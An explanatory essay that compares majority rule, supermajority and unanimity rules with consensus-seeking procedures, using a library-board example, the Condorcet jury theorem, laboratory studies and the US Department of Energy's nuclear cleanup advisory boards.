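# Consensus-Seeking and Majority Rule in Group Decisions: Consistency, Practicality and Information Loss

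## What is being compared

A group decision rule turns the preferences of several people into one decision for all of them. Juries, company boards, international organisations and households all have such rules, written or not. Schippers and Rus (2021), in *Majority Decision-Making Works Best Under Conditions of Leadership Ambiguity*, name majority rule and unanimity rule as the two that groups use most. Under majority rule, the group adopts the option that more than half of those voting support. Under a unanimity rule, it adopts an option only if every member votes for it. Supermajority rules require a share between these two, often two-thirds. Consensus-seeking, by contrast, is a procedure in which the group works towards an outcome that every member can accept, with or without a formal vote at the end.

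Researchers disagree about how these procedures affect consistency, information loss and practicality. Consistency means that a group's own choices or judgments do not contradict one another. Authors include different conditions in the term, so any claim about consistency has to state which ones it covers. Information loss occurs when relevant knowledge or opinions held by members never reach the discussion, the decision or the record. The risk is greatest with private information, which only one member has. Practicality is how far a decision names a concrete step that someone can carry out.

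One view is that majority rule is better because the search for agreement mutes dissent and ends in vague advice, while a vote produces something people can act on. Another is that consensus-seeking is better because members who need each other's agreement share more of what they know and then support the result. A third is that the rule matters little once members can talk freely. The disagreement is partly real and partly the result of people using the same word for different procedures, which a small example helps to tell apart.

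### Nine votes, split 5 to 4

A nine-member library board is considering a proposal to open on Sundays. Five members are for it and four are against. The default, meaning what happens if the group reaches no decision, is usually that things stay as they are. Here, the library would stay closed on Sundays.

Under majority rule, five votes are enough to open the library. A two-thirds rule requires six, so the library stays closed. Unanimity requires all nine, so a single vote against opening would keep it closed.

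If the library already opened on Sundays and the proposal were to close it on Sundays, the same nine people, with the same opinions, would vote four for and five against, and the proposal would fail under every rule.

| Rule | Votes needed for a change | If the library is now closed on Sundays | If it is now open on Sundays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 5 of 9 | It opens | It stays open |
| Two-thirds | 6 of 9 | It stays closed | It stays open |
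| Unanimity | 9 of 9 | It stays closed | It stays open |

Under majority rule, the members' opinions alone decide the outcome. Under the other two rules, the outcome also depends on which option is the library's default, because the side that prefers the default needs fewer votes: four under the two-thirds rule and one under unanimity.

Whether it is good that four board members can keep the library shut depends on who they are and what they stand to lose. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, an experimental study of how people choose voting thresholds, starts from cases where minorities have rights that need protecting and a high threshold protects them. It also cites Abraham Lincoln's objection that minority rule "as a permanent arrangement" is inadmissible. The four fit both descriptions, since a high threshold protects them as a minority and also lets them overrule the majority.

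### Two kinds of unanimity

The table assumes that there is a default, but sometimes there isn't one. If the board has to choose between two names for a new branch and requires a two-thirds majority, a 5 to 4 split leaves the branch without a name.

In *The Value of Consensus*, Puca, Saral and Sepe (2023) classify unanimity rules by what happens when a group is not unanimous. In their laboratory experiment, groups of five people guess whether a box holds mostly red or mostly blue balls. Under what they call veto unanimity, the group's answer is blue unless all five vote red. Under consensus unanimity, the group makes no decision unless all five vote for the same colour. US criminal juries use consensus unanimity. A split jury neither convicts nor acquits, and a new trial may follow. Puca and colleagues say that most earlier research studied the veto form and overlooked the difference.

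If the library board splits 5 to 4 under veto unanimity, the library stays closed on Sundays and the meeting is over. Under consensus unanimity, the board has not finished. It continues until all nine members agree on either option or it gives up, and then something else has to determine what happens. The library will be closed next Sunday either way, but the four opponents can win by holding out only if they have a veto. Under consensus unanimity they too need nine votes, and a deadlock is not a win for them. Puca and colleagues built this into the payments by giving each member 100 units for a correct group decision, nothing for a wrong one, and one unit for no decision.

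*Veto power in committees* (2010) defines a veto as a right to block decisions without the ability to secure one's preferred outcome alone. This definition works when there are many options, but it fails when there are only two and one is the default, because a member who prefers the default can secure it by blocking.

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, use "Veto" for another rule, majority rule with veto power. Each member can consent, dissent or veto, and a proposal passes if a majority consents and nobody vetoes. At the library, a proposal with a 5 to 4 majority would pass if the four dissented but fail if any of them vetoed. Bouton and colleagues use "Unanimity" for what Puca and colleagues call veto unanimity. Puca and colleagues classify the United Nations Security Council under veto unanimity, while Bouton and colleagues classify it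 under majority with veto power. The second classification fits better, since each of the Council's ten elected members can vote no without blocking a proposal.

### Consensus as a result and as a procedure

"Consensus" can mean an agreement or the process of reaching one. University of Minnesota Extension's *Consensus Building* (2017), a tip sheet for community groups, uses the word for both. The process involves hearing every concern and making an honest effort to meet the legitimate ones, and the result is a decision that everyone agrees to support, even if it does not fully satisfy everyone.

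International standards bodies use a definition with the same two parts. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of technical terms, defines it as general agreement, with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important party, together with an effort to reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity. Someone has to judge which opposition is sustained and which parties are important. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) describes a committee on information security standards in which a fairly small group of active members took it upon themselves to make that judgment.

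The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, treats consensus as a procedure. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, advises the chair of a working group against asking whether everyone is happy with choice A, because someone will always be unhappy with it. The chair should instead ask, "Can anyone not live with choice A?" and then ask for reasons. The group either changes the proposal to meet the objection or explains why the change isn't worth making. If the objector is still unsatisfied but the chair judges that the group has truly considered and answered the objection, there is "rough consensus" and the group can proceed.

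Resnick judges consensus by whether the group has addressed objections, rather than by how many people are on each side. Even when a hundred people support a protocol, there is no consensus if five have said that it will congest the network and nobody has replied. There can be rough consensus with only five people in favor and a hundred against, if the hundred are recruits repeating an objection that the group has already answered. A lack of opposition also proves little. Resnick does not count it as consensus when a tired objector gives in and says "do what you want", or when two objectors each drop their complaint in exchange for the other's silence, which leaves both problems unsolved.

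Under this procedure, the library board's 5 to 4 split does not decide the outcome by itself. The chair asks the four for their reasons. Suppose that two worry about staffing, one worries about heating costs, and one would prefer a quiet Sunday. The board might agree to Sunday afternoons in term time only, which all nine can accept. The table does not include that outcome because its voting rules take the proposal as fixed. The procedure depends heavily on the chair, as Resnick acknowledges, but an objector who thinks that the chair has misjudged can appeal.

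### Counting and talking

A decision rule can therefore alter an outcome in two ways, which *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2016) calls aggregation effects and communication effects. An aggregation effect comes from the counting rule alone, with members' views held fixed, while a communication effect comes from discussion that changes those views. When the library opens under majority rule but stays closed under a two-thirds rule, the difference is purely an aggregation effect, because nobody has spoken or changed their mind. If a member points out that no buses run on Sundays and two supporters switch sides, the resulting 3 to 6 defeat is a communication effect.

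Majority voting without discussion makes a group more likely than an individual to give the answer most people already favour. If 70 per cent of people get a question right, a random group of three will get it right 78 per cent of the time, and a group of nine about 90 per cent. If 70 per cent get it wrong, the same arithmetic makes groups wrong more often than individuals.

The effect is less tidy with two linked choices. Suppose an investment club of three chooses twice between a safe and a risky option, and expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, requires the same answer both times. One member picks safe twice, another picks risky twice, and the third picks safe and then risky. The club votes 2 to 1 for safe and then 2 to 1 for risky, so it is inconsistent even though two of its three members are consistent. Baillon and colleagues calculate how often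 this would happen in a population where 30 per cent choose safe twice, 30 per cent choose risky twice and 40 per cent switch from safe to risky. Although 60 per cent of these people are consistent, 56.8 per cent of randomly drawn groups of three would switch from safe to risky.

Any comparison of groups with individuals has to allow for this. To do so, Baillon and colleagues recorded each person's choices before the discussion and applied the voting rule to them. The difference between that result and the group's actual decision measured the effect of discussion.

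### Questions with and without a right answer

How much a group can achieve by talking depends on the question. An intellective task has an answer that someone can show to be correct, such as whether the last train leaves before the concert ends. A judgmental task, such as choosing what colour to paint the hall, has no correct answer and is decided by tastes or values. The audience must also be able to follow the demonstration, so the same problem can be intellective for a group of accountants and close to a matter of opinion for a group of their clients. Most committee business mixes the two. For example, whether Sunday opening fits the library's wage budget is an intellective question, while whether longer hours are worth more than a quiet street is a judgmental one.

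*Group Decision Making and Normative Versus Informational Influence* reports an experiment that tested intellective and judgmental issues under both unanimity and majority rule. Members influenced each other mainly through information on the intellective issue, and mainly through norms, meaning what the others expected or approved of, on the judgmental issue. Both tendencies were stronger under unanimity. Preferences shifted most on the judgmental issue under unanimity, and the groups that decided that issue by majority were the least satisfied with both the discussion and the result. Baillon and colleagues, whose judgmental tasks were choices between lotteries, found almost no communication effects on those tasks. Others can press a person to give up a moral or social position, but perhaps have much less influence over a private taste for risk. "Judgmental" covers a wide range of issues,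 so a result for one kind may not apply to another.

### One word, several procedures

Organisations that decide "by consensus" apply different tests. The U.S. Code, in its provisions on committees that negotiate federal regulations, defines consensus as unanimous concurrence among the interests represented, but lets each committee agree on another definition. Van den Bossche, in *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision making*, explains that the World Trade Organization has a consensus when no member present formally objects. Silence counts as agreement, and any of the 166 members can block a decision, but only if it attends. In February 2025 a handful of members blocked a request from 66 others to bring an agreement on electronic commerce into the organisation's treaty framework. *Overcoming Challenges*, guidance from The Open Group, a technology standards consortium, describes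 "unanimity minus two", under which a proposal passes with up to two dissenters. A library board using that rule could approve Sunday opening by consensus with a vote of seven to two, whereas a single formal objection would block the proposal under the World Trade Organization's rule.

Laboratory studies vary just as much, even two that share the title *The Value of Consensus*. In the experiment by Puca and colleagues, a lone dissenter under "consensus" leaves the group with no decision. In Breitmoser and Valasek (2017), committee members state an opinion, red or blue, before they vote. They all vote blue if everyone said blue, and red if even one member said red. A single member who says red therefore decides the outcome, which Puca and colleagues would call a veto. Breitmoser and Valasek argue that the exact threshold does not affect their theory, because members who all play their best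 strategy will state the same opinion anyway. That is a fair defence of the theory, but real committees often contain someone who disagrees. In *Voting as a War of Attrition* (Kwiek, Marreiros and Vlassopoulos, 2019), "consensus" means that two sides hold out, at a cost, until one gives way, so members can show how strongly they care by holding out longer. None of these matches the practice that Resnick describes, or that of a citizen advisory board on nuclear cleanup looking for wording its members can accept.

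Even within a single experiment, a label such as "consensus" can refer to more than the number of votes required. In the experiment by Puca and colleagues, the voting rule also determined how many of the five members it took to start or end a discussion. Under majority rule, three members could start a discussion and three could end it. Under veto unanimity, all five had to agree to start one, but any one member could end it. Under consensus unanimity, any one member could start a discussion, but all five had to agree to end it. If groups under "consensus" talk more in this design, the cause may be the need for five matching votes or the power of any one member to prolong the discussion.

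## The case for majority rule

Supporters of majority rule hold that a group argues better when a vote will settle the matter. They also hold that the majority's judgment is usually reliable, even when the voters never speak to each other.

### Competing for the undecided

W. F. Lawless, who teaches mathematics and psychology at Paine College in Georgia, and several co-authors have made the fullest case that majority rule is better because it encourages argument. Their work grew out of a dispute over nuclear waste. The US Department of Energy has citizen advisory boards at many of the sites where it is cleaning up radioactive contamination. It asked the boards to "work toward consensus" but let each choose its own rule, and in 2005 four boards sought consensus while five voted by majority. In *Consensus Seeking Versus Truth Seeking*, Lawless, Bergman and Feltovich (2005) argued that the department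 had given bad advice. They claimed that seeking consensus slows the cleanup and reduces trust, while competition between ideas speeds the cleanup and increases trust. They call this competition "truth seeking", a term that partly assumes what they are trying to show.

Lawless and Whitton (2006), in *The Reduction of Risk Perception*, describe how the competition is supposed to work. A handful of opponents who care about the question frame the discussion, set its pace and drive the search for a solution, while most other members stay neutral. Each side needs the neutrals' votes, so it has to make a case that persuades them. The neutrals act as judges, and their presence keeps the contest civil. Lawless, Whitton and colleagues (2010), in *An Update on Stakeholder Participation in the Environmental Cleanup of Radioactive Wastes*, add that opponents who want to win will bring the best evidence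 they can find, which sorts good ideas from bad and leaves the group with concrete options to vote on.

Suppose two members of a nine-member library board want to replace the boiler, two want to keep it, and five have no view. Under majority rule, either pair needs three of the five to win. If one pair calls the boiler dangerous, the other has a strong reason to bring in the inspection report. The vote then decides whether the library orders a new boiler.

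On this account, consensus-seeking removes the pressure. It tries to turn neutrals into active participants and deliberately lowers the barriers to speaking. Lawless and Whitton object that the group then cannot exclude any view, however uninformed, and that people whose beliefs go unchallenged have little reason to learn. They see the barriers under majority rule as a benefit. When technical arguments dominate, members who don't know the subject find it hard to compete, so they either learn or stay neutral and judge the arguments.

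The mechanism depends on having enough neutrals. If five of the nine board members already agree when they arrive, they can win without persuading anyone. Some consensus procedures also leave claims open to challenge. The Internet Engineering Task Force's version, for example, requires groups to answer objections. Lawless and colleagues say that members of the consensus-seeking board at Hanford, in Washington State, may not contradict each other with scientific facts. That rule governs discussion, so a board that votes by majority could adopt it too.

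### Perceived risk and determined risk

Lawless and Whitton distinguish "risk perceptions", people's beliefs about how dangerous something is, from "risk determinations", which rest on scientific evidence. They expect consensus-seeking to favour perceptions, because nobody tests them, and to produce statements of a shared moral outlook. They expect majority rule to favour determinations and specific actions, and they think a board cannot concentrate on both its outlook and its actions at once.

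In one of Lawless and Whitton's examples, the risk researcher Paul Slovic and colleagues used questionnaires in 1991 to predict that negative images associated with a planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain would harm tourism in Las Vegas. Ten years later, Las Vegas was still the fastest-growing community in the United States. Lawless and Whitton treat this as a case of perceptions misleading people, but the repository had not opened, so the prediction had hardly been tested.

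The distinction is useful, although determinations need challenging too. Lawless and Whitton themselves note that scientists often settle their differences in private and then give the public an account that leaves out the uncertainty. A determination can establish how likely a tank is to leak, but how much a community should pay to make a leak less likely is a question of judgment, which better evidence narrows but can't settle.

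Lawless and Whitton concede that there is "nothing wrong with arriving at consensus". They object only to seeking it, which they say promotes groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a group's drift into agreement at the expense of critical thought. They report that the Savannah River board in South Carolina, which votes by majority, reaches consensus about as often as the Hanford board. If so, the number of unanimous decisions is weak evidence of which procedure a board uses or how well it argues.

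They also grant that factions can capture either procedure, and that neither is better "in an absolute sense". But they describe the trade-off as one between "moral authoritarianism" and a faster cleanup, which leaves little doubt about which they prefer. Lawless had also drafted a minority report for members of the Savannah River board, so he was not a detached observer. The 2010 paper adds a drawback of majority rule, which is that a group is less likely to end up with a consistent worldview when opponents polarise the debate.

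### A minority that can block

The other complaint is that consensus-seeking gives a few members the power to stop what the rest want. Lawless (2019), in *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams*, calls it "minority control" for this reason. In 2005, for instance, the Hanford board could not sign a joint letter drafted by the chairs of the boards because the State of Oregon refused.

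Lawless finds the same complaint in *European Governance* (2001), the European Commission's White Paper on reforming how the European Union makes decisions. The Commission wrote that the need for consensus in the European Council "often holds policy-making hostage to national interests", and it wanted the Council to decide more of these matters by qualified majority.

This supports the point about blocking more strongly than it supports majority rule. The European Council is the summit of national leaders, while the Council is where their ministers meet and can vote, so the Commission was partly complaining that questions had gone to the wrong body. A qualified majority is also a supermajority. *The Narrow Constraints of European Governance by Majority Rule*, a reply to the White Paper, quotes its advice that ministers should vote as soon as a qualified majority seems possible, rather than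 keep talking in search of unanimity. The reply accepts that this would have sped up economic integration, but compares the Commission to generals who are always fighting the last war.

### Physics, measured and borrowed

Lawless often states the theory in the language of physics, and most of that language is analogy.

The *uncertainty relations* are an example. In quantum mechanics, the more precisely a particle's position is fixed, the less precisely its momentum can be. Lawless and Whitton propose similar trade-offs for groups, between uncertainty about a plan and uncertainty about how fast the group carries it out, and between uncertainty about energy and uncertainty about time. They give no units for these quantities and no way to measure them. In their pilot experiment, which they present as a test of the relations, they counted how many decisions groups made and how many an outsider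 judged practical. Neither count measures a quantity in the relations.

The *oscillators* come from electronics. Lawless (2019) compares a debate to a circuit in which the opposing sides store and release information like a capacitor (C), the audience responds like an inductor (L), and the audience's reluctance acts as resistance (R). The circuit's natural behaviour follows from the equation Lf² + Rf + 1/C = 0, where f shows whether a disturbance keeps swinging or dies away. Lawless sets L and C to 1 and tries different values of R:

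- With R = 0, f is imaginary and the swings never end. This stands for two sides talking past each other with no audience.
- With R = 2, both solutions are −1 and the swings stop. This stands for a compromise.
- With R = 3, the solutions are about −0.4 and −2.6. This stands for one side winning.

The algebra is correct, and a real circuit with these values would behave this way. But Lawless chose the values "not knowing the units" and did not measure any audience's resistance. The circuit illustrates a real dispute, in which two federal agencies argued for almost seven years over closing waste tanks, but it adds no further evidence. Lawless's latest statement of the theory, *Toward tunable advantages of quantum-like teams* (2026), treats each team member as an oscillator, with terms for work pace, burnout and the influence of colleagues. It refers to the "metaphorical nature of the analogy"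 and acknowledges that estimating the terms would be very difficult.

*Entropy*, a measure of disorder or of a distribution's spread, comes closest to being measured. Lawless used a related statistic, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to study whether oil companies and armies in freer countries have fewer redundant staff. In 2017, for example, Exxon produced about as much oil as Sinopec with roughly an eighth of the employees. The headcounts are real, but they are not evidence about voting rules. For the advisory boards, Lawless infers high "entropy production" from one board's quick action. The 2026 paper mostly correlates national statistics, such as income per person and the number of days it takes to start a business. The argument about opponents and neutrals does not depend on any of this and has to be judged by how boards and experimental groups behave.

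### The Condorcet jury theorem

The case for majority rule as a way of counting is much older. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, considered a choice between two options, one of them correct. Each voter independently picks the correct option with the same probability, *a*. As the group grows, the accuracy of a majority vote rises towards 100 per cent if *a* is above one half and falls towards zero if *a* is below one half.

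Suppose the nine library board members have to judge whether the boiler will fail this winter, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. As in the earlier example of a group of nine, a majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. All nine will be right only 4 per cent of the time (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). If the board needed a unanimous vote to decide anything, it would deadlock in about 96 cases out of 100.

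The 4 per cent figure needs more careful interpretation under a veto. If the board keeps the old boiler unless enough members vote to replace it, requiring more votes makes the board miss more failing boilers but replace fewer sound ones.

| Votes needed to replace | Replaces a failing boiler | Keeps a sound boiler | Right overall, if half of boilers are failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
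| 6 of 9 | 73% | 97% | 85% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 99.6% | 73% |
| 9 of 9 | 4% | Almost 100% | 52% |

Unanimity almost never wastes money on a new boiler, but overall it barely beats tossing a coin.

These figures depend on the members judging independently. If all nine repeat what one engineer told them, the board is right 70 per cent of the time, however many people vote. This makes Condorcet's argument hard to combine with Lawless's. Lawless wants a few opponents to sway the neutrals, but neutrals who follow the same speaker no longer supply separate judgments. The vote may still be accurate if the neutrals are good at telling which speaker is right, but Condorcet's theorem would not explain that accuracy.

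People also find it hard to allow for shared information. *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making* (Fischler and Sorkin, 2006) describes an experiment in which participants made a judgment and then saw the estimates of two advisers. One adviser's information was independent, while the other's overlapped with the participant's own to varying degrees. As the overlap grew, participants gave more weight to the adviser who tended to agree with them and too little to the independent one. They kept following the majority of the three opinions, and so used the information less efficiently.

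Condorcet also assumes that voters are equally skilled. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, Shapley and Grofman consider five independent voters, two of whom are right 90 per cent of the time and three 60 per cent. A simple majority is right 87.7 per cent of the time, which is less often than either expert alone. The best of the three methods they compare gives each expert a third of the votes and each of the others a ninth, and is right 92.7 per cent of the time. The experts then decide the vote when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides it when they don't. Giving everyone an equal vote therefore makes a group less accurate than it could be when skills differ and the group knows who the experts are.

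### Tests with people and simulations

Sorkin, West and Robinson (1998), in *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, compared a simple majority with stricter voting rules in groups of five and seven people. Each member saw a noisy display and voted yes or no on whether it contained a signal. In this type of task, the display is typically a set of gauges whose average reading depends on whether a signal is present, but the readings vary randomly enough to make the answer uncertain. The experimenters then applied a voting rule to the votes. Groups did best under a simple majority, worse under stricter rules and worst under unanimity.

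Some members voted yes more readily when the rule was stricter, which may be a sensible way to stop the group from missing every signal, but the stricter rules still did worse. The ideal groups that Sorkin, West and Robinson modelled showed the same pattern, so human error cannot be the whole explanation. A yes-or-no vote does not record how confident each member was, and a unanimity rule then uses only whether anyone voted no.

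The result comes purely from how the votes are combined, though, and further rounds of voting can recover some of what a single count loses. Fischler and Sorkin describe a simulated jury whose members vote at the same time, see how the others voted, revise their estimates and vote again until enough of them agree. Each juror knows how skilled and how biased the others are, as few real committee members do. Under some conditions, such a jury comes close to the accuracy it would have if the members pooled their exact estimates.

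Groups can combine opinions in many more ways when there are more than two options. *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions* (Hastie and Kameda, 2005) compared nine rules. According to Cognition and Culture's *Long live the majority!*, simulated group members used imperfect cues to judge which of ten patches held the most resources, and each rule turned their judgments into a group choice. Under the plurality rule, the patch with the most votes wins. Under averaging, every member estimates the value of every patch, and the group chooses the patch with the highest average estimate.

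Plurality did about as well as averaging, although it requires only one vote from each member instead of ten estimates. It also regularly beat the "best member" rule, under which the group follows whoever has the best record. Hastie and Kameda then ran a similar task with psychology students, combining answers given without discussion. The best member rule did not beat plurality in any condition.

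However, plurality is not majority rule in the strict sense, since with nine voters and ten patches, a patch could win with two votes. Cognition and Culture also cautions that the members were all equally expert and never talked. Discussion can work better than voting on a mathematical or logical problem, because one person who can explain the right answer often persuades a group in which most people started out wrong.

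Real voters may also leave it to others to gather information. Tindale and Kameda (2017), in *Group Decision-Making from an Evolutionary/Adaptationist Perspective*, describe a follow-up in which six-person groups chose where to look for resources and gathering information was costly. Some members gathered information while others relied on them, and this mix was stable because some members still benefited from gathering it even when others did not. In simulations and an experiment, majority decisions outperformed both a single expert and isolated individuals over a broad range of conditions, even though members were not punished for leaving the work to others.

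### When half is the wrong threshold

Even so, one half is not the right threshold for every question. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, point out that Condorcet gives each voter a single accuracy, although voters can make two kinds of error. A doctor can diagnose a disease that isn't there (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative), and may be much more prone to one than the other.

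Let a₊ be the share of members who say yes when yes is correct, and a₋ the share who say no when no is correct. For a large group to be right in both situations, the share of yes votes it requires, q, must satisfy

1 − a₋ < q < a₊

The left side is the share of members who will mistakenly say yes, and the right side is the share who will correctly say yes. A group can tell the two situations apart by using a threshold between these shares. Majority rule's threshold of one half lies between them only if members are right more than half the time in both situations.

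In one of the paper's examples, yes is correct 70 per cent of the time and both errors are equally bad. Members who judge as well as they can on their own will then lean towards yes. On the paper's assumptions, they say yes 91 per cent of the time when it is correct and 64 per cent of the time when it isn't, so each is right about 75 per cent of the time. A large group voting by majority will almost always say yes, so it is right only 70 per cent of the time, less often than its own members. If the group instead requires 75 per cent of the votes for a yes, its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as it grows.

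In another example, a false positive is ten times as harmful as a false negative. This makes members so cautious that only 17 per cent vote yes when yes is correct, and 2.5 per cent when it is wrong. A majority would never vote yes, so Marshall and colleagues set the threshold at 3.5 per cent. Four yes votes in a group of a hundred are then enough, and accuracy again approaches 100 per cent.

More harmful false alarms call for a lower threshold here because the members have already allowed for that harm in their votes. If they instead report only what the evidence suggests, the threshold has to be higher to guard against false alarms. Suppose that the library board members are still right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not a boiler is failing, but only one boiler in ten is actually failing. A simple majority then makes the wrong decision about 10 per cent of the time, while requiring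 six votes out of nine halves that to 5 per cent. Whoever sets the threshold therefore needs to know what the members' votes already take into account.

The same inequality is an argument against unanimity. Requiring every vote sets q to 1, which cannot be below a₊. If members sometimes fail to vote yes when yes is correct, a large enough group voting independently will almost never decide yes.

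## The case for seeking consensus

These calculations assume that members vote once, independently, on a fixed proposal. Defenders of consensus-seeking care more about what happens before the vote. They argue that a group that needs everyone's agreement has to address what each member knows, that members then support the result, and that outsiders find a united group hard to ignore. Each argument could hold without the others. For example, a board might pool its knowledge well even if the agency it advises ignores its recommendations.

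### Objections need answers

Defenders of consensus-seeking think it protects information that only some members have, which a majority could otherwise ignore. Suppose eight of the nine members of a library board want to buy a new boiler, and the ninth knows that the old one is under warranty until March. Under majority rule, the ninth can say so and may well persuade the others, but if the eight are in a hurry, they can vote without replying. If the board is seeking consensus, it can't finish until it has dealt with the warranty.

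Members of the Hanford board similarly said that winning over a like-minded faction was not enough, and that they had to find common ground, which meant trying to understand all their colleagues' points of view. Their accounts appear in *The Hanford Advisory Board* (Sager and Zakaras, 2014), a defence of the board by a philosopher and a political scientist that draws on interviews with 16 people who knew it well. The board had 37 members at the time, including representatives of tribes, local governments, site workers and environmental groups. Some were former engineers and others had no scientific training, so the experts had to explain themselves in words the rest could follow.

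Lawless and Whitton count it as a strength of majority rule that uninformed members struggle against technical arguments. Bradbury, Branch and Malone (2003), who worked at a laboratory run for the Department of Energy, see more danger in this. Their *An Evaluation of DOE-EM Public Participation Programs* covers seven of the department's cleanup sites. Interviewees warned that when a board relies heavily on current and former site workers, newcomers become too deferential and critics can call the board a captive of the department. The department had set up the boards to hear a range of community views, which a board dominated by technical members no longer provides.

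The Internet Engineering Task Force has made answering objections a working practice. Its unofficial creed, from a 1992 talk by Dave Clark, rejects "kings, presidents and voting". A chair who wants a sense of the room may ask each side to hum. In one of Resnick's examples, an objector says that protocol Y is more elegant than protocol X and easier to program. Others reply that they already have a lot of code similar to X, and that an untested Y might not work well with other systems. If the group has weighed that trade-off, the chair can go ahead even if the objector is still unhappy.

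Much of this benefit comes from the duty to answer objections, which a group could adopt without seeking consensus. The library board could require a reasoned reply to every objection and then decide by majority. The Task Force is also unusual in having no formal membership, which makes strict voting impossible, as Crocker (2013) notes in a review of a draft of Resnick's document. And Resnick was partly describing an ideal, because the document was written in response to participants often letting the majority win without considering the minority's concerns.

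### Support for the result

Members who lose a vote can keep fighting the decision. If a library board votes 5 to 4 to open on Sundays, the four opponents may try to cut the funding for it next year. They would have less reason to do so if all nine members had agreed to open on Sunday afternoons in term time.

The four may accept the new proposal because they dislike it less than the original, or because the others listened to them. Only the second reason would make people more willing to support a decision reached by consensus than the same decision reached by majority vote. A majority can also soften a proposal to please its opponents, although it doesn't have to.

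The Department of Energy had a practical interest in people's support. Weeks (2000), in *Advice – and Consent?*, explains that it wanted public participation to legitimise its decisions, so that lawsuits and protests would not block them. Opponents had already used lawsuits, lobbying and advocacy to make it change its environmental practices. The department also wanted policies that were acceptable to the people affected as well as technically sound, according to an earlier evaluation that Weeks quotes. Board members did not do the cleanup themselves, so their support largely meant not obstructing it. When the department's headquarters began planning with less consultation in 2002, people told Bradbury and colleagues that they could turn to other means, including the courts.

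The most encouraging case is Fernald, a former uranium plant in Ohio, where residents had sued over contamination and deeply distrusted the department. The advisory board there helped the community agree to keep a large volume of less contaminated waste on the site, while the department shipped a smaller, more contaminated volume elsewhere. Few communities would welcome keeping such waste. In 1995 the board made recommendations on the site's future use, how clean it should be, where the waste should go and what to do first. The department and its regulators adopted them almost entirely. One resident said of the department's staff, "We don't hate them any more." According to Weeks, an accelerated plan that included on-site disposal saved an estimated $3 billion.

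However, agreement was easier to reach at Fernald than at most sites. Fernald was fairly small, its only remaining mission was cleanup, and the community depended less on the department for jobs. The site's managers also ran a broad programme of meetings and personal contacts outside the board. Bradbury and colleagues attribute good relationships largely to frequent contact over several years, and they heard similar praise at Savannah River, where the board votes. The people of Fernald may have accepted the plan because they spent years talking to the department, regardless of their board's decision rule.

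### Advice that is hard to dismiss

An agency that dislikes a recommendation passed by 5 votes to 4 can side with the four dissenters. It has no such allies if the recommendation is unanimous, especially when the members come from groups that usually disagree. Board members told Bradbury and colleagues that consensus recommendations from a body with diverse views were valuable and influential. But they said this was because the department had to acknowledge a board's recommendations, take them into account and explain any it did not carry out, which helps a board that decides by majority vote just as much.

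Sager and Zakaras give this argument a philosophical basis in their concern about "bureaucratic domination", which occurs when officials have wide discretion and the interests of the people they affect do not adequately constrain it. Hanford had a long history of this. Between 1944 and 1957 the site released radioactive iodine into the air, despite documented knowledge of the risk of thyroid disease. The public learned the extent of the contamination only after the department released 19,000 pages of documents in 1986. Sager and Zakaras argue that residents need to be able to judge and challenge an agency's plans. In their view, the Hanford board helps with both, and its consensus makes its challenges more credible because the department can't dismiss them as the views of environmental activists. State and federal regulators can also cite the board's advice when they press the department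 to change course.

Their main example concerns beryllium, a metal whose dust can cause serious lung disease. In April 2009 the board warned in its consensus advice that 42 per cent of Hanford workers had been exposed to it, and that 27 had confirmed cases of chronic disease. Five months later the department replied that its safety rules were already stricter than those in the private sector. The board tried again in February 2010. That November, after a series of articles in a local newspaper, the department promised to address many of the board's concerns, and it eventually carried out most of the recommendations. Sager and Zakaras acknowledge that little might have changed without the newspaper's coverage. One person they interviewed gave much of the credit to a single board member who kept pressing the issue.

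The board's wider record looks weaker. Sager and Zakaras classified the department's responses to 395 recommendations from five separate years between 1994 and 2011. The department agreed to change what it was doing in 4 per cent of cases, mostly in how it involved the public. It did not respond to 30 per cent and disagreed with 16 per cent. These figures probably understate the board's influence, because the department was more willing to adjust its plans earlier, when board committees first saw them. One member said that the board often issued formal advice only after the committees had failed to reach agreement with the department. Even so, 4 per cent is low for advice that is supposed to be hard to dismiss.

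Sager and Zakaras name four features that make the Hanford board effective: members without term limits, seats for organised interests, early informal contact with officials, and the involvement of several agencies. Their list does not include consensus, which may even hinder the board's role as a check on the department. Many members come from towns that depend on Hanford for jobs and are reluctant to criticise the department publicly. Sager and Zakaras say this tension can keep the board from speaking out. Majority rule would not necessarily help, since the critics might lose the vote. For this reason, Weeks, who is sceptical of consensus on divided boards, doubts that majority rule would bring in broader views where many people's interests are tied to the department.

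Defenders also say that a consensus decision is safer from later reversal, because no losing side wants to reopen it. This applies to the board's members but not to the agency they advise. In 2002, people at most of the sites Bradbury and colleagues visited feared that headquarters was undoing a decade of collaboration by making plans without them. Years of agreement with local officials gave the boards little protection when the decisions moved to Washington.

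### Shared and conflicting interests

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge offers a more general account of when consensus is appropriate. Weeks draws on her distinction, from *Beyond Adversary Democracy*, between two kinds of democracy. A *unitary democracy* assumes that its members can find a common good, and relies on equal status, face-to-face discussion and consensus. An *adversary democracy* assumes that members' interests conflict and tries to protect those interests equally, usually through majority rule and secret ballots.

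If the nine library board members all want a warm building at a reasonable price, they share an interest, and a disagreement about boilers is mostly about facts. They have good reason to keep talking until they agree. But if they have to close one of two branches, and each member lives near one of them, more discussion may not reveal any common good, because one neighbourhood will lose its library whichever branch they choose.

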